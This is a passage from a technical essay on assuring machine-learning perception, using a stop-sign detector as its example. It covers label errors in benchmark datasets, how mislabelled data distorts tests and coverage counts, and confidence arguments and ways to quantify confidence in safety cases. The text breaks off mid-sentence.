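Coverage counts and tests for shortcuts both depend on correct descriptions of each image. A target label is the answer the model should learn to give, such as a box around a stop sign. An attribute tag records a condition from the team's list, such as "heavy rain", and the team uses it to count coverage.

A wrong target label undermines the claim that the detector meets its requirements, because the team tests the detector against the labels. If enough training labels are wrong, the data may also be insufficient to develop a good model. A wrong attribute tag undermines relative completeness. A detector can still learn from a dry-day photograph tagged "heavy rain", but the team will count the photograph in the wrong cell.

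Hawkins and colleagues ask teams to check the accuracy of labels and other metadata. But in the stop-sign example, the accuracy requirement covers only the bounding boxes, so a team could appear to meet all five data requirements even if its weather tags were chosen at random.

### Errors in ten benchmark test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For each set, they used a model's predictions on examples it had not trained on to estimate how often people had mistaken one class for another. They then flagged the examples where the model most strongly predicted a different label. Five crowd workers checked each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers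 agreed with its original label.

The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples as errors. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. The rate in ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, was about 6%.

These are minimum rates, because nobody had checked the examples the model didn't flag. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. More than half of the images with label problems, though, showed both the labelled object and another from the list of classes.

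Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the label errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th after the correction, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes.

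The reversal may be partly an artefact. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet errors, and the corrected labels were its predictions, which the workers had confirmed. This favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and probably also the closely related ResNet-18.

### Missing objects in driving datasets

Some objects in an object detector's data may have no label at all. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, re-labelled the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes. The original labels included 896 pedestrians. Under the paper's default criteria, another 228 had no box and 156 had a badly placed one, so about 30% of the pedestrians were missing or misplaced. The figure ranges from 18% to 49% depending on how small or doubtful a pedestrian can be and still count.

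*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the group's earlier work to four datasets, using 5,000 hours of paid labelling. Experts searched 500 or 600 images from each dataset for every visible object, and the group compared the results with the original labels and with its own new ones.

| Dataset | Objects reviewed | Missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels |
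|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 5,908 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 2,072 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 4,666 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11,594 | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure is so high partly because the original labellers deliberately left some regions unlabelled, and the experts counted objects there too. Across the whole dataset, the new labels include 22,710 objects that the old ones lack, or 57% of the original number of boxes. Only 397 of these, or 1% of the original number, are outside the excluded regions, at least 40 pixels tall and strongly agreed on by the annotators. A safety case that gives a rate of missing labels therefore has to state which objects count.

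Wrong classes were much rarer than missing or misplaced boxes. Annotators can also disagree about whether an object is there. In the 5,000 COCO images that the researchers re-labelled, the original labels include 75 stop signs and the new ones 52. Penquitt and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to ambiguous objects and inconsistent criteria. Some of the 23 signs missing from the new labels may well be real, because reviewers accepted two thirds of the COCO boxes that appeared only in the original labels.

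The choice of labels can greatly change a detector's score. On KITTI, the average precision of the detector RT-DETR fell from 78.5% with the original labels to 27.3% with the new ones. RT-DETR had trained on KITTI's original labels and had probably learned which objects to ignore. The average precision of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, and it moved from fourth of six detectors to first. The researchers nevertheless conclude that rankings were largely stable across the datasets.

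### Why 3% wrong labels cannot verify a 1% requirement

The stop-sign detector must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. Suppose the team tests this on 10,000 frames labelled as having no stop sign, but the labellers overlooked a sign in 300 of them, or 3%.

A perfect detector reports all 300 signs and appears to fail, with a false-report rate of 3%. Another detector reports a sign in only 90 frames and passes with 0.9%. But even if all 90 reports are correct, it has missed 210 real signs. These misses don't count in the test of missed signs either, because the signs aren't labelled.

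More generally, if a share *ε* of the test labels are wrong and the model disagrees with a share *d* of the labels, its true error rate lies in the range

|*d* − *ε*| ≤ true error rate ≤ *d* + *ε*.

If 3% of the labels are wrong (*ε* = 3%) and the model disagrees with 1% of the labels (*d* = 1%), its true error rate is between 2% and 4%. The model appears to meet a 1% requirement exactly but must violate it, because it can only agree with 99% of the labels by repeating some of the wrong ones. With *d* = 3%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 6%.

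If experts re-examine only the frames where the detector and the label disagree, the detector can look better while the errors it shares with the labellers stay hidden. In the example, the experts would examine the 90 reports, find that all the signs are real and reduce the false-report rate to zero. They would not find the 210 missed signs, because there the label and the detector agree. The team therefore also needs to check a random sample of the agreements. About 2% of these are wrong in the example, so a sample of 200 would probably contain about four overlooked signs.

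### What adjudication changed in retinal grading

Even medical specialists disagree about the right label. The AMLAS guidance cites *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a study of retinal photographs from people with diabetes. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable images for diabetic eye disease. They then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication.

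Individually, the specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease identified in that consensus. By majority vote, they had found 88.1%, so a team that used the vote as the truth would have labelled 11.9% of these patients as having mild disease or none. Some disagreements arose because dust on the lens resembled a lesion, and others because the specialists drew the line between grades in different places and had to agree on more precise definitions.

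Hawkins and colleagues cite the study by Krause and colleagues for a 30% relative reduction in one model's errors after a switch from majority-vote labels to adjudicated ones. For moderate or worse disease, however, none of the three models compared in the study scored better on the adjudicated labels. The earliest model's AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.942, a higher-resolution version's fell from 0.978 to 0.960, and the final model's stayed at 0.986. Adjudication therefore made the improvement from the first model to the last look larger. This is a good reason to adjudicate, but a team shouldn't expect better labels to raise a model's score.

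Adjudication is expensive, so the researchers used it for only 3,737 of the development images, or 0.22%. They used these images to choose settings such as the resolution, and left the other 1.7 million with their ordinary grades. They say this small set substantially improved the model.

### How a nearly empty cell can look full

Suppose a team has a million images, and 0.1% of them show heavy rain. A program tags the images automatically. It finds 95% of the heavy-rain images and wrongly tags 1% of the others:

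- 950 of the 1,000 heavy-rain images get the tag.
- 9,990 of the other 999,000 images also get it.

Only 950 of the 10,940 tagged images, or about 9%, are genuine. For a condition with frequency *π*, a tagger that finds a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly tags a share *f* of the rest gives

genuine share = *πs* ÷ (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

This tagger labels about 99% of the images correctly, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Even if it found every heavy-rain image, the share of its heavy-rain tags that are correct would still be only 9%. To raise that share to 90%, it would have to wrongly tag no more than about one in 9,500 of the images without heavy rain.

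The team might need 59 images in a cell to support a claim that the miss rate is under 5%. If it picks 59 tagged images at random, about five will show heavy rain. If the model misses nothing in those five, they support only a claim that the miss rate is below 45%.

The false tags can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the detector misses 40% of signs in heavy rain and 1% in other conditions. Among the tagged images it will miss

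0.087 × 40% + 0.913 × 1% ≈ 4.4%,

which is within the 5% limit.

Errors also accumulate when an image needs several tags. If each of the six stop-sign attributes is tagged correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 74% of the images are in the correct cell.

False tags can be removed quickly. The annotators that Penquitt and colleagues hired took about two seconds to answer each simple question about an object. At that speed, one person could check all 10,940 tagged images in about six hours, although judging how heavy the rain is may take longer. This check would not find the 50 heavy-rain images that the program missed, which are among nearly a million untagged images. Losing them barely changes the count, but they may be unusually hard images, such as rain at night, that the team particularly needs.

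### Tagging by vision-language models

A vision-language model can tag millions of images by answering questions such as "Is it raining heavily?" about each one. Abbaspour and colleagues include these models in their data pipeline to select images automatically. They warn that automatic labelling models make errors, and that these errors are slow for people to review because they are unpredictable.

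A model's average score on a general benchmark doesn't show whether its tags are good enough for cell counts. The team needs to know how often the model detects each condition when it is present and how often it tags the condition when it is absent. For rare conditions, the second rate has to be tiny. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that this rate is below 0.01% for heavy rain would take about 30,000 images without heavy rain and no false tags among them. Checking a random sample of the tagged images is much easier. If only 26 of 300 images tagged "heavy rain" really show it, the true share is probably between 6% and 12%, and the team knows that the cell count is badly wrong.

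Results for a related task, finding errors in object labels, are not encouraging. Penquitt and colleagues used Grounding DINO to propose objects that the original labels had missed or misplaced. When they accepted every proposal, they found at least 98% of the label errors, but at most 2% of the proposals were genuine errors. When they kept only proposals above the best confidence cut-off for each dataset, 28% to 57% of those were genuine, and they found 44% to 62% of the errors. A model may do better or worse on weather labels.

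The mistakes may also follow a pattern. The model in the earlier example used a shortcut, reporting rain because somebody was holding an umbrella. If a team tags its images with such a model, the "rain" cells will fill with images of umbrellas, including some taken on sunny days, and may lack images of wet roads without pedestrians.

Asking people to confirm the model's suggestions is of limited help because the suggestions can bias their answers. In a study by Penquitt and colleagues, annotators who saw a proposed class for kitchen objects in COCO were more likely to choose it than annotators who saw no proposal, by an average of 17 percentage points. There was no such increase for KITTI. But heavy and moderate rain are probably easier to confuse than KITTI classes such as car and tram, so a team should have people tag at least a sample without seeing the suggestion. In the study, labelling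 without a suggestion took about twice as long.

### Why clustered errors matter more than the average

The retina specialists' majority vote was wrong about whether a patient had moderate or worse disease in 35 of 1,813 images, or 1.9%. But 25 of those errors were among the 210 patients who had it, an error rate of 11.9%. A report that gave only the average would hide the higher error rate among the patients the test is meant to find.

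Errors in driving data cluster too. In the Cityscapes validation images, re-labelling increased the total number of objects by 2% but the number of bicycles by 59%, partly because the original labellers sometimes marked a dense group of bicycles with a single group label, and the comparison leaves out group labels. In COCO, 80% of the missing boxes were for objects less than 40 pixels tall.

Small objects are often distant, and the stop-sign detector has to work up to 80 metres away. Suppose labellers overlook 3% of all stop signs, and every overlooked sign is among the most distant 10%. Then 30% of the distant signs have no label, compared with 3% if the errors were spread evenly. As with the overlooked pedestrians in dark clothes, the detector may learn to ignore distant signs without any penalty in the test.

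Wrong tags can also cluster. If the program confuses heavy rain with wet roads in sunshine, the false tags will fill the cells for rain by day and leave the cells for rain at night empty. The team should therefore estimate error rates separately for each important condition.

### Evidence about labels, and what it can miss

AMLAS suggests three kinds of evidence that labels are accurate: agreement among several annotators, expert checks of a sample, and data from diverse sources. A team can also use automatic tools to look for errors.

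Annotators can correct each other's errors only if they don't all make the same ones. The retina specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so any case that all three had missed stayed in the reference standard as healthy. Voting on labels also can't recover an object that nobody has marked. In the 2026 audit, at least 11 people voted on the class of each box, but 4% to 12% of the visible objects had no box.

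Correcting labels with too few votes can add errors. Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people a single question about each box, "Is it a pedestrian?", and the answers left so much uncertainty that the corrected labels contained several hundred new errors. They conclude that low-quality correction introduces more errors than it removes. Their most careful procedure used an average of 48 answers per box and took more than three times as long.

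Error-detection tools find labels that conflict with a model's predictions. In the 2026 comparison, three specialist tools all did worse overall than ranking Grounding DINO's proposals by confidence. ObjectLab, for example, found 28% of the errors in COCO, and about a third of the labels it flagged were wrong. In the 2025 study of pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed, mainly because the underlying detectors had also missed those pedestrians. These tools are therefore least useful where the labeller and the model have the same weakness.

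An audit of a random sample can reveal such shared errors and puts an upper bound on how common they are. Suppose the stop-sign detector disagrees with 0.6% of the test labels and the requirement is a true error rate of at most 1%. The true error rate cannot exceed the disagreement rate plus the label error rate, so the team needs to show that at most 0.4% of the labels are wrong. Finding no label errors in a random sample of 748 images supports this with 95% confidence. The team must also allow for sampling error in the 0.6%.

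The limit depends on the auditor's accuracy. In the 2026 audit, a single expert reviewed each image, so the missing-object rates leave out any object that the expert overlooked. The published margins, such as 18.6% ± 1.7 points for Pascal VOC, also treat every object as independent, although a labeller may have missed several objects in the same image. A random sample can easily miss a rare condition such as heavy rain, so the team should draw a separate sample for each condition that matters.

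The team can sometimes check tags against a source other than the image. It can calculate the height of the sun from the time and place of the recording, and compare the rain tags with the wiper settings. Using these records avoids repeating a labeller's mistakes but can introduce others. A driver may leave the wipers on after the rain has stopped, and a building may block the glare from a low sun.

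## Assurance deficits and the confidence arguments that accept them

The stop-sign team will still have known gaps, however many labels it checks. These gaps are its assurance deficits, and the team needs a place to explain why it can accept each one. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed putting these reasons in a separate confidence argument, linked to the safety argument at marked points.

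### Why confidence gets an argument of its own

Safety engineers usually put everything into one argument. Hawkins and colleagues complain that engineers include anything that might bear on safety, sometimes "just in case", which makes the arguments rambling and hard to review. In their scheme, the safety argument contains only claims about the system that help explain how it controls a hazard, such as "The detector finds stop signs in heavy rain". A claim like "Our labellers took a training course" goes in the confidence argument, because it is only a reason to trust the labels.

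Just by drawing the diagram, an author makes three kinds of assertion that need support:

- Asserted context: the documents and assumptions attached to a claim are the right ones. For the detector, one such document is the list of six conditions, from rain to damage.
- Asserted solution: the evidence is good enough for the claim it supports. It has to be both trustworthy and appropriate. An accurate count of synthetic rain images is trustworthy, but it may be inappropriate as evidence about real rain.
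- Asserted inference: the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above them. AMLAS, for example, infers from four properties of the data that the data is sufficient.

An assurance claim point (ACP), drawn as a small black rectangle on the line between two boxes, marks each of these places. The confidence argument for each point has to convince a sceptical reader that there are grounds to believe the assertion, that the team has identified the deficits, and that the remaining ones are too minor to cause concern.

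For each remaining deficit, the team must support at least one of two claims. The first is that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist. To judge this, the team considers what it would probably find if it filled the gap. If nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, for example, the team considers how likely the analysis would be to find one. The second claim is that the rest of the safety argument is not sensitive to the deficit, so the system would still be safe enough even if significant counter-evidence existed.

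Hawkins and colleagues use an insulin pump to illustrate both kinds of argument. The pump's design document was written in a commercial word processor, which might have corrupted it. The team argues that nobody has reported such a fault in the software, and that tests on the real pump would reveal any error in the document. The argument from testing is stronger because it holds even if the document is wrong. It is usually stronger for gaps in data too, because a team can't claim that counter-evidence is unlikely without some idea of how the model behaves in the missing conditions, which it would have learned from the missing images.

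### One deficit from start to finish

Suppose the team in the stop-sign example wants 600 images of heavy rain for development but has only 40, so it adds synthetic ones by using a program to draw rain on 560 photographs taken in dry weather. It also tests the detector on 500 synthetic images of heavy rain, and the detector misses 2% of the signs. With the synthetic images included, the number of images in each cell appears sufficient.

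The team first has to state the deficit, including the claim in doubt and the reason for the doubt. For example, the team could write, "We do not know whether the detector finds 95% of stop signs in real heavy rain, because all our test images of heavy rain are synthetic." This is more useful than "We have too few images of heavy rain", which is no longer true if synthetic images count. It also identifies the claim point, which is on the line between the test results and the claim about heavy rain.

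In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues say that a team using simulation should identify how the simulation differs from the real world and demonstrate that the differences are not material. Here the simulator might leave out drops on the lens, spray from lorries and reflections on the wet road. Burton and Herd warn that synthetic data can reduce labelling errors but make it more likely that unknown triggering conditions go undetected.

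Next, the team looks for counter-evidence, which here means real signs in real rain that the detector misses. Suppose the team borrows photographs of 40 different signs from a project with a similar camera. If the detector misses six, the team has a serious problem, because a detector that met the 5% limit would miss six or more only about 1% of the time. If the detector finds all 40, the result is encouraging, but the deficit remains because the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 7%.

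The team then has several options:

| Option | What the team does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Photographs at least 59 more signs in real heavy rain and tests the detector on them | Performance in storms unlike the ones it photographed |
| Test | Drives the car towards a sign under sprinklers on a test track | The effect of dark skies and spray from traffic |
| Restrict the domain | Keeps the car off the road in heavy rain | Whether the car recognises heavy rain in time and can stop safely |
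| Monitor | Compares detections with a map of known stop signs and logs every miss | How many signs the car will miss before anyone responds |
| Accept | Keeps the synthetic images and records its reasons | Everything in the original deficit |

It could also change the design, for example by letting the car use the map to stop at signs the camera misses. The safety argument would then depend less on the detector's performance in rain, although the map would need its own evidence.

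Hawkins and colleagues say that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect its risk, which depends heavily on how people will use the car. Suppose each car passes 20 stop signs a day, 1% of them in heavy rain. A fleet of 5,000 driverless cars would approach 1,000 signs in heavy rain every day. If the detector completely missed one in 100 of these, ten cars a day could drive through a stop sign. Sending a crew out for a few wet weeks would take little effort compared with that risk, so accepting the deficit would be indefensible.

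Twenty test cars would approach about four signs a day in heavy rain. If each car has a safety driver who takes over in such weather, the team could reasonably accept the deficit for a while. Its record might contain:

- Deficit: we do not know whether the detector finds 95% of stop signs in real heavy rain.
- Counter-evidence sought: we tested 40 signs in borrowed photographs. The detector found them all, which supports only a miss rate below about 7%.
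- Sensitivity: drivers take over when the wipers reach full speed, so the car does not rely on the detector in heavy rain.
- Decision: accept for 20 test cars until 31 March, while a crew collects real images.
- Reopen if: a driver takes over late, the detector misses a sign in any rain, or anyone proposes driving without a safety driver.

The entry about drivers is the weakest. In the Tempe crash, the safety operator was looking at her phone, so the team should check the cars' logs to confirm that its drivers do take over.

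Several things would make the acceptance unjustified. If the same program drew the rain in the development and test images, the detector may have learned to cope with that program's streaks, and the 2% miss rate would be weak evidence about real rain. A lack of complaints would not be evidence about performance in rain if the cars had driven only in a dry summer. A second camera behind the same wet windscreen would be a poor backup, because it could fail for the same reason. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise safety case authors to check whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. Finally, a decision that was sound for 20 cars would no longer be justified if the company added 5,000 driverless ones and nobody reviewed the decision.

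### What AMLAS leaves off the diagram

AMLAS attaches its data argument at a claim point, so the whole argument is a confidence argument. But it deals mainly with the grounds for belief, and it includes no claim that the team has identified the assurance deficits or that the remaining ones are tolerable.

The team could put the heavy-rain record in the validation results, where Hawkins and colleagues expect any shortfall to be justified. But a reviewer who looked only at the diagram would see a circle for the completeness results and no sign that most of the heavy-rain data is synthetic.

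Paterson and colleagues leave out more in the journal version. Their opening claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. The context for this claim is the requirements themselves, along with descriptions of the environment, the system and the component. They say a confidence argument may be appropriate for each of these, but they do not draw them, to keep the pattern clear.

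This is understandable in a template, but they also say that a complete description of an open-world environment is particularly hard to write. The diagram therefore omits the confidence argument where a reviewer has most reason to want one.

Hawkins and colleagues accept in their 2011 paper that a large safety case may not have room for a confidence argument at every claim point, and they advise giving priority to the assertions behind the most significant reductions in risk. The description of the environment is surely one of these, since the requirements and the data both depend on it. A team that copies the AMLAS diagram should therefore put back the claim point for that description.

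### Grading the uncertainty of each assertion

Once a team has marked its claim points, it still needs to know which ones are weakest. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd use a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow to distinguish four levels of uncertainty. For the detector in heavy rain, they might look like this:

- Level 1 is chance variation in the world. The detector may find a sign in one frame and miss it in the next because the raindrops have moved.
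- Level 2 is uncertainty about a probability. After 40 signs without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%.
- Level 3 is uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete and relevant. The 40 photographs may all come from one storm.
- Level 4 is uncertainty about how the system and its surroundings work. Perhaps drops on the lens matter far more than rain in the air, and nobody on the team knows it.

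Uncertainty at each level is mild if the team knows enough to make a precise judgement, such as a reliable probability, and severe if it can make only a partial or imprecise one. If the team cannot make any judgement, the uncertainty amounts to ignorance. Burton and Herd define a high-confidence safety argument as one whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at all four levels.

The levels help explain why more data sometimes adds little confidence. If the detector found every sign in 10,000 independent synthetic images, the team could estimate that the detector's miss rate on synthetic rain is below 0.03%. This would almost eliminate the level 2 uncertainty about synthetic rain, but it would not reduce the level 3 uncertainty about whether synthetic rain resembles real rain.

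Burton and Herd apply the scheme to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Three of the five rows in their table concern a safeguard, similar to SMIRK's safety cage, that detects inputs unlike the training data.

| Claim | Assertion | Problem | Uncertainty | Suggested improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input space is defined well enough | Solution | Incomplete understanding of what a pedestrian is | Severe or even ignorance, level 4 | Detect all obstacles, restrict the environment, keep gathering evidence in use |
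| The derived safety requirements are complete and consistent | Inference | The chosen properties may not reflect the weaknesses that matter | Level 3 | Systematic safety analysis based on test results |
| Safeguards limit the effects of remaining errors | Context | Unfamiliar inputs are hard to define | As in the first row, and the network is hard to interpret | As in the first row |
| The same claim | Solution | It is hard to show that the safeguard detects unfamiliar inputs | Levels 3 and 4 | Dedicated tests, including synthetic and augmented data |
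| The same claim | Inference | It is unclear how much unfamiliar inputs add to the failure rate | Severe | Safety analysis and targeted experiments |

Under the suggestion in the first row, the car avoids every obstacle, human or not, so the safety case no longer depends on an exact definition of a pedestrian. A stop-sign team could similarly make the car slow down at every junction, whether or not it detects a sign. Both changes reduce what the team needs to know, which may be easier than obtaining the missing knowledge.

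The suggestion to test the safeguard on synthetic data is less convincing, because the difficulty is at levels 3 and 4, and synthetic images raise a new level 3 question about how realistic they are.

The table also doesn't let a reviewer rank all five rows by severity. Only two rows state how severe the uncertainty is, another refers back to the first, and the other two give only levels. Burton and Herd give no procedure that would lead two reviewers to the same grade. The scheme is most useful for working out what kind of evidence is missing.

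### When to stop, and what counts as tolerable

A confidence argument has its own context, evidence and inferences, and a sceptic could demand a further confidence argument for each. Burton and Herd describe a similar regress in statistics, which they call the "uncertainty escalator". Someone can ask whether a probability is statistically significant, then whether the assumptions behind the significance test are right, then how anyone knows they are right.

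Hawkins and colleagues stop breaking down the grounds for belief when no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document is positive evidence for the claim. This ends the regress but is a weak test, since one photograph of a sign correctly detected in the rain would pass it. The rest of the confidence argument has to establish that the evidence is enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, set a much higher standard. They want the justification for deploying a system to be indefeasible, meaning that the team has considered and countered objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. An advantage of this standard is that the stopping point depends on the decision being made. Doubt about whether the borrowed photographs came from a sufficiently similar camera could change the decision about 5,000 driverless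 cars, but would hardly affect the decision about 20 cars whose drivers take over in the rain. However, somebody still has to decide which doubts are credible, and that person may be under pressure to launch.

The criterion for a tolerable deficit is harder to define. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts assess the risk by judging how likely the assertion is to be false and how much that would damage the safety argument. In the rain example, the experts would have to guess the miss rate in real heavy rain, which is what the team doesn't know.

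A team can get around this by assuming the worst case, that the detector misses every sign in heavy rain. If the car would still be safe enough, the team doesn't need to estimate the miss rate. The 20 test cars may be safe enough under this assumption, provided their drivers are reliable, but the driverless fleet clearly would not be.

Comparing cost with risk also requires an upper limit on risk. Without one, a team could accept a deadly gap because closing it would be very expensive. If the team can neither afford the data nor show that the risk is below the limit, it should restrict where the car drives or keep it off the road.

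### Authors who look only for support

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) discusses Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

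Nancy Leveson of MIT is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. As Hawkins summarises her criticism, people who write safety cases look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached and tend to ignore evidence against it. Writing the case after the system is finished makes this worse, because by then it is expensive to act on a serious objection.

A separate confidence argument doesn't automatically solve the problem, because its top claim is that "sufficient confidence exists" and the same author may write it with the same hopes. In the rain example, he could cite the program's realistic appearance, its popularity with other companies and the 2% miss rate, and never look for a photograph of real rain. Requiring him to identify deficits helps only if he looks for them seriously.

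In eliminative argumentation, the author lists defeaters for a claim and gains confidence in it by eliminating them. For the rain images, the list might include "the program leaves out drops on the lens" and "the test images come from the same program as the training images". The author can eliminate the second by testing on real photographs.

This gives the author a reason to look for problems, but its value, like that of coverage, depends on the quality of the list. If the team gets credit for the share of items it eliminates, it also has an incentive to list items that are easy to eliminate.

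Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two approaches. In Assurance 2.0, the method they advocate, developers build a positive argument, explore defeaters vigorously and record how they resolved each one. Some doubts will remain. For example, developers may have good reasons to design a system that tolerates two faults, but three could still occur. They then have to consider how likely that is and what the consequences would be, and record a conscious judgement that the risk is acceptable or unavoidable.

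They also recommend that evaluators write their own "sentencing statement", which sets out their understanding of the system, assessment of the case and decision on deployment. This is a useful check because someone other than the author has to explain why the argument is good enough. An evaluator who had to write down why synthetic rain was acceptable would be more likely to notice that nobody had tested with real rain.

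### Challenging the argument while writing it

Hawkins thinks that better practice will help more than new notations or tools. His method has six stages. The team develops one level of the safety argument, looks for significant challenges to it, decides how to answer them and makes the necessary changes. It repeats these four stages for each level. Independent reviewers then look for challenges the team missed, and after deployment the team monitors and updates the case.

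A team can answer a challenge by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitoring for counter-evidence. The main benefit is probably that the team considers challenges early. For example, a team working on stop-sign recognition could ask whether it will get enough images of real rain while it is writing its data requirements, and then schedule recording for the wettest months. If it waited until just before launch to ask, its only option might be to add artificial rain to photographs taken in dry weather.

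Hawkins suggests recording the challenges and answers but hiding them from the main diagram unless a reader wants to see them. This keeps the argument readable, but a reviewer has to know that the record exists and ask for it.

His example, again an insulin pump, shows how much depends on someone thinking of the right challenge. The team's hazard log initially lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Drawing on experience with earlier pumps, the team then adds a fourth, allergic reactions to the pump's materials. The similar pump in the 2011 paper had a fifth hazard, electric shock, which is missing from the 2025 example even after the team has answered its challenges.

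The example is deliberately simple, and a different pump might pose no such danger. But the confidence argument for the hazard log relies on a rigorous process, qualified people and thorough review, and a hazard could still be missing from the log with all three in place. Hawkins sensibly adds a system for users to report new hazards.

Neither paper measures whether its method helps people find mistakes. The 2011 paper reports only preliminary experience of clearer arguments, and Hawkins leaves validation on more complex examples and by independent developers to future work. A direct test would be to plant flaws in several safety cases, such as test images from the same program as the training images, and count how many reviewers find with and without separate confidence arguments. The test would need to be fairly large, because a difference between finding 12 of 20 flaws in one format and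 15 of 20 in the other could easily be due to chance. It should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who objected to everything would find every planted flaw.

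## Putting numbers on confidence

A confidence argument usually ends with a word such as "sufficient" or "tolerable", which readers can interpret differently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people disagreed about what "a fair chance" of success meant. Numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously concerned about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

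Researchers have proposed many ways to express confidence as a number. We can compare them by applying each to the same four AMLAS claims: that the stop-sign team's data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

### Counting eliminated doubts

The simplest method is to list the reasons to doubt the claims and count how many the team has eliminated. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber describe this as a Baconian probability, written x|y and read as "x out of y". Suppose reviewers raise three doubts about each of four claims. If the team eliminates all three for relevance, accuracy and balance, but only one for completeness, its score is 10|12.

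The 83% is the share of doubts the team has resolved, not the probability that the data is good. Diemert and colleagues note that confidence should rise as the team resolves doubts, but that the method doesn't define by how much. The score would be the same whether the two remaining doubts were trivial or were that all the heavy rain data is synthetic and nobody has photographed signs at dusk. It would also fall if a reviewer thought of four more doubts, even though the data hadn't changed and the team now understood it better. The list of open doubts is therefore more useful than the score.

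### Leaving room for ignorance

If the reviewer gives a 70% probability that the data is complete, ordinary probability requires her to give a 30% probability that it is incomplete. But she may have no evidence that anything is missing, and simply too little evidence to rule it out. Dempster–Shafer theory lets her leave some of the probability unassigned. She could assign 0.70 to "complete" and 0.05 to "incomplete", leaving 0.25 unassigned. Her belief in completeness is then 0.70, and its plausibility, which is one minus her belief in incompleteness, is 0.95.

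Suppose she assigns 0.95 to each of the four claims and 0.01 to its opposite, and leaves the remaining 0.04 uncommitted. If her evidence for each claim is independent, her belief that all four are true is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, and the plausibility is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. The gap between these figures shows how much her belief could change with more evidence.

Combining conflicting opinions is harder. Suppose exactly one of the four claims is false, and two reviewers try to work out which. One is 99% sure it is accuracy, and the other is 99% sure it is completeness. Both give the remaining 1% to balance. Dempster's original rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales what is left, which gives a 100% probability that the false claim is balance, even though both reviewers thought this very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that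 nobody has satisfactorily settled how to apply the theory.

### What four claims at 95% add up to

The data meets its requirements only if all four claims are true. If each has a probability of 95% and they are independent, the probability that all four are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

Without assuming independence, we can add the claims' chances of being false. Each is 5%, so the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, and the chance that all four are true is at least 80%. That chance is exactly 80% if no two claims are ever false together, and 95% if all four are always false together.

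AMLAS also requires the claim that the data requirements are the right ones. Including it at 95% confidence lowers the overall confidence to 77% by multiplying and 75% by adding doubts. Confidence falls much further in an argument that needs 256 independent claims, each at 99%. Multiplying then gives about 8%, and adding doubts gives no assurance.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* when they examined an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One small fragment of the argument had seven components, and each needed 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about uncertain future events.

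### Why one team's claims are not independent

The same people usually collect the stop-sign images, tag them and write the data requirements. If they misunderstand where the car will drive, the images may be irrelevant, incomplete and unbalanced all at once. The team also uses the same weather tags to check completeness and balance, so a flaw in the tags can weaken the evidence for both. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from software in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. Two claims about keeping programs separate, one about time and the other about memory, may both depend on the same operating system kernel.

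A Bayesian network can represent a common cause. It is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which ones depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the team understands where the car will drive. If it does, each of the four claims has a 99% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 59% chance. Each claim still has an overall probability of 95%, but the probability that all four are true is

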